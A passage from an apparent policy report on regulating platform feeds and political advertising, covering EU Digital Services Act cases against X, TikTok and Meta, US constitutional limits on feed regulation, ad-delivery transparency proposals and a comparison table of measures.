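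The Commission has opened cases against X, TikTok and Meta, the three companies that matter most here. It opened the X case in December 2023 and fined the company two years later over its checkmark, a defective ad archive and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 it widened the remaining investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, the company's AI model. The TikTok case, opened in December 2024 after the Romanian election, concerns manipulation of the platform's recommendations and its handling of political ads. The Meta case, opened in April 2024, covers the reduced visibility of political posts and the loss of CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to follow public posts during elections. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. At the start of 2026 it had not yet decided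 in any of the three cases whether a feed's ranking had put an election at risk.

### US limits on regulating feeds

In the United States, even the DSA's cautious approach might conflict with the First Amendment. A 2021 Florida law barred large platforms from using ranking algorithms on posts by or about candidates, with an exception for paid promotion. A Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views they expressed. Lawmakers in both states wanted to stop what they saw as discrimination against conservatives.

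The Supreme Court considered the two laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024 and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that a platform is expressing itself, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to correct the ideological balance. The decision therefore protects an owner who prefers one party as well as one who removes extremists.

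The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own standards. Engagement-based ranking comes close to this, so a law that regulated only ranking by predicted clicks and replies might survive. But the platforms also demote some kinds of content, and X's weights reflect how much the company thinks a reply should count. A company could argue that these choices express its own message. Requiring an optional chronological feed seems easier to defend than requiring balance, because the platform could still show its own ranking to everyone who wants it.

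### Publishing delivery data

Transparency rules face fewer legal obstacles. In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court relied on disclosure as one reason spending caps were unnecessary. Broadcasters already keep a public political file of candidates' and issue advertisers' requests to buy airtime, and must post each request online within one business day.

Votta and colleagues want ad libraries to include each ad's optimisation goal and delivery settings. If the goal had been listed, Bär and colleagues could have separated German parties that paid for clicks from those that paid for reach. Researchers would also need exact spending figures and the make-up of the audience each advertiser requested.

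Platforms may answer that such data would reveal business secrets or help advertisers cheat the auction. A library could reduce both risks by covering only political ads and releasing the most sensitive figures after polling day, though an overcharged campaign would then find out too late. A disclosure law could also be unconstitutional. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a Maryland law that required online publishers to disclose details of political ads, because it compelled newspapers to publish information and keep records for the state. A rule limited to the largest platforms would be more likely to survive a challenge, since the court stressed the burden on the press.

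Publishing data on ad prices would let a losing candidate find out whether she had paid more than her rival to reach the same voters, and it would give regulators evidence for stronger rules, though it would not lower anyone's price.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | The largest gaps in budgets | Money spent before the period starts, cheap subscriptions, hidden payments and organic reach |
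| Fixed public grants | Poor campaigns' lack of money for a first round of ads | Rich campaigns' ability to spend more |
| Ad ban with free airtime | Paid advantage in ads | Advantage in feeds, and disputes over who gets airtime |
| Lowest rate for candidates | Overcharging on television and cable | Online ads, and the lead of the richer side |
| Flat price | Price gaps between parties | Budget gaps, and platforms' preference for cheaper voters |
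| Separate political auction | Competition from shops, and the total volume of ads | Rich campaigns' ability to outbid poor ones |
| Quota of impressions | Unknown candidates' lack of visibility | Who qualifies and who pays |
| Random delivery | Skewed choice of voters within an audience | Higher costs for small campaigns, and targeting by list |
| DSA duties | Hidden ranking rules and the lack of an unprofiled feed | Political balance, and the effect of past recommendations |
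| Published delivery data | Outsiders' inability to check prices and delivery | The prices and budgets themselves |
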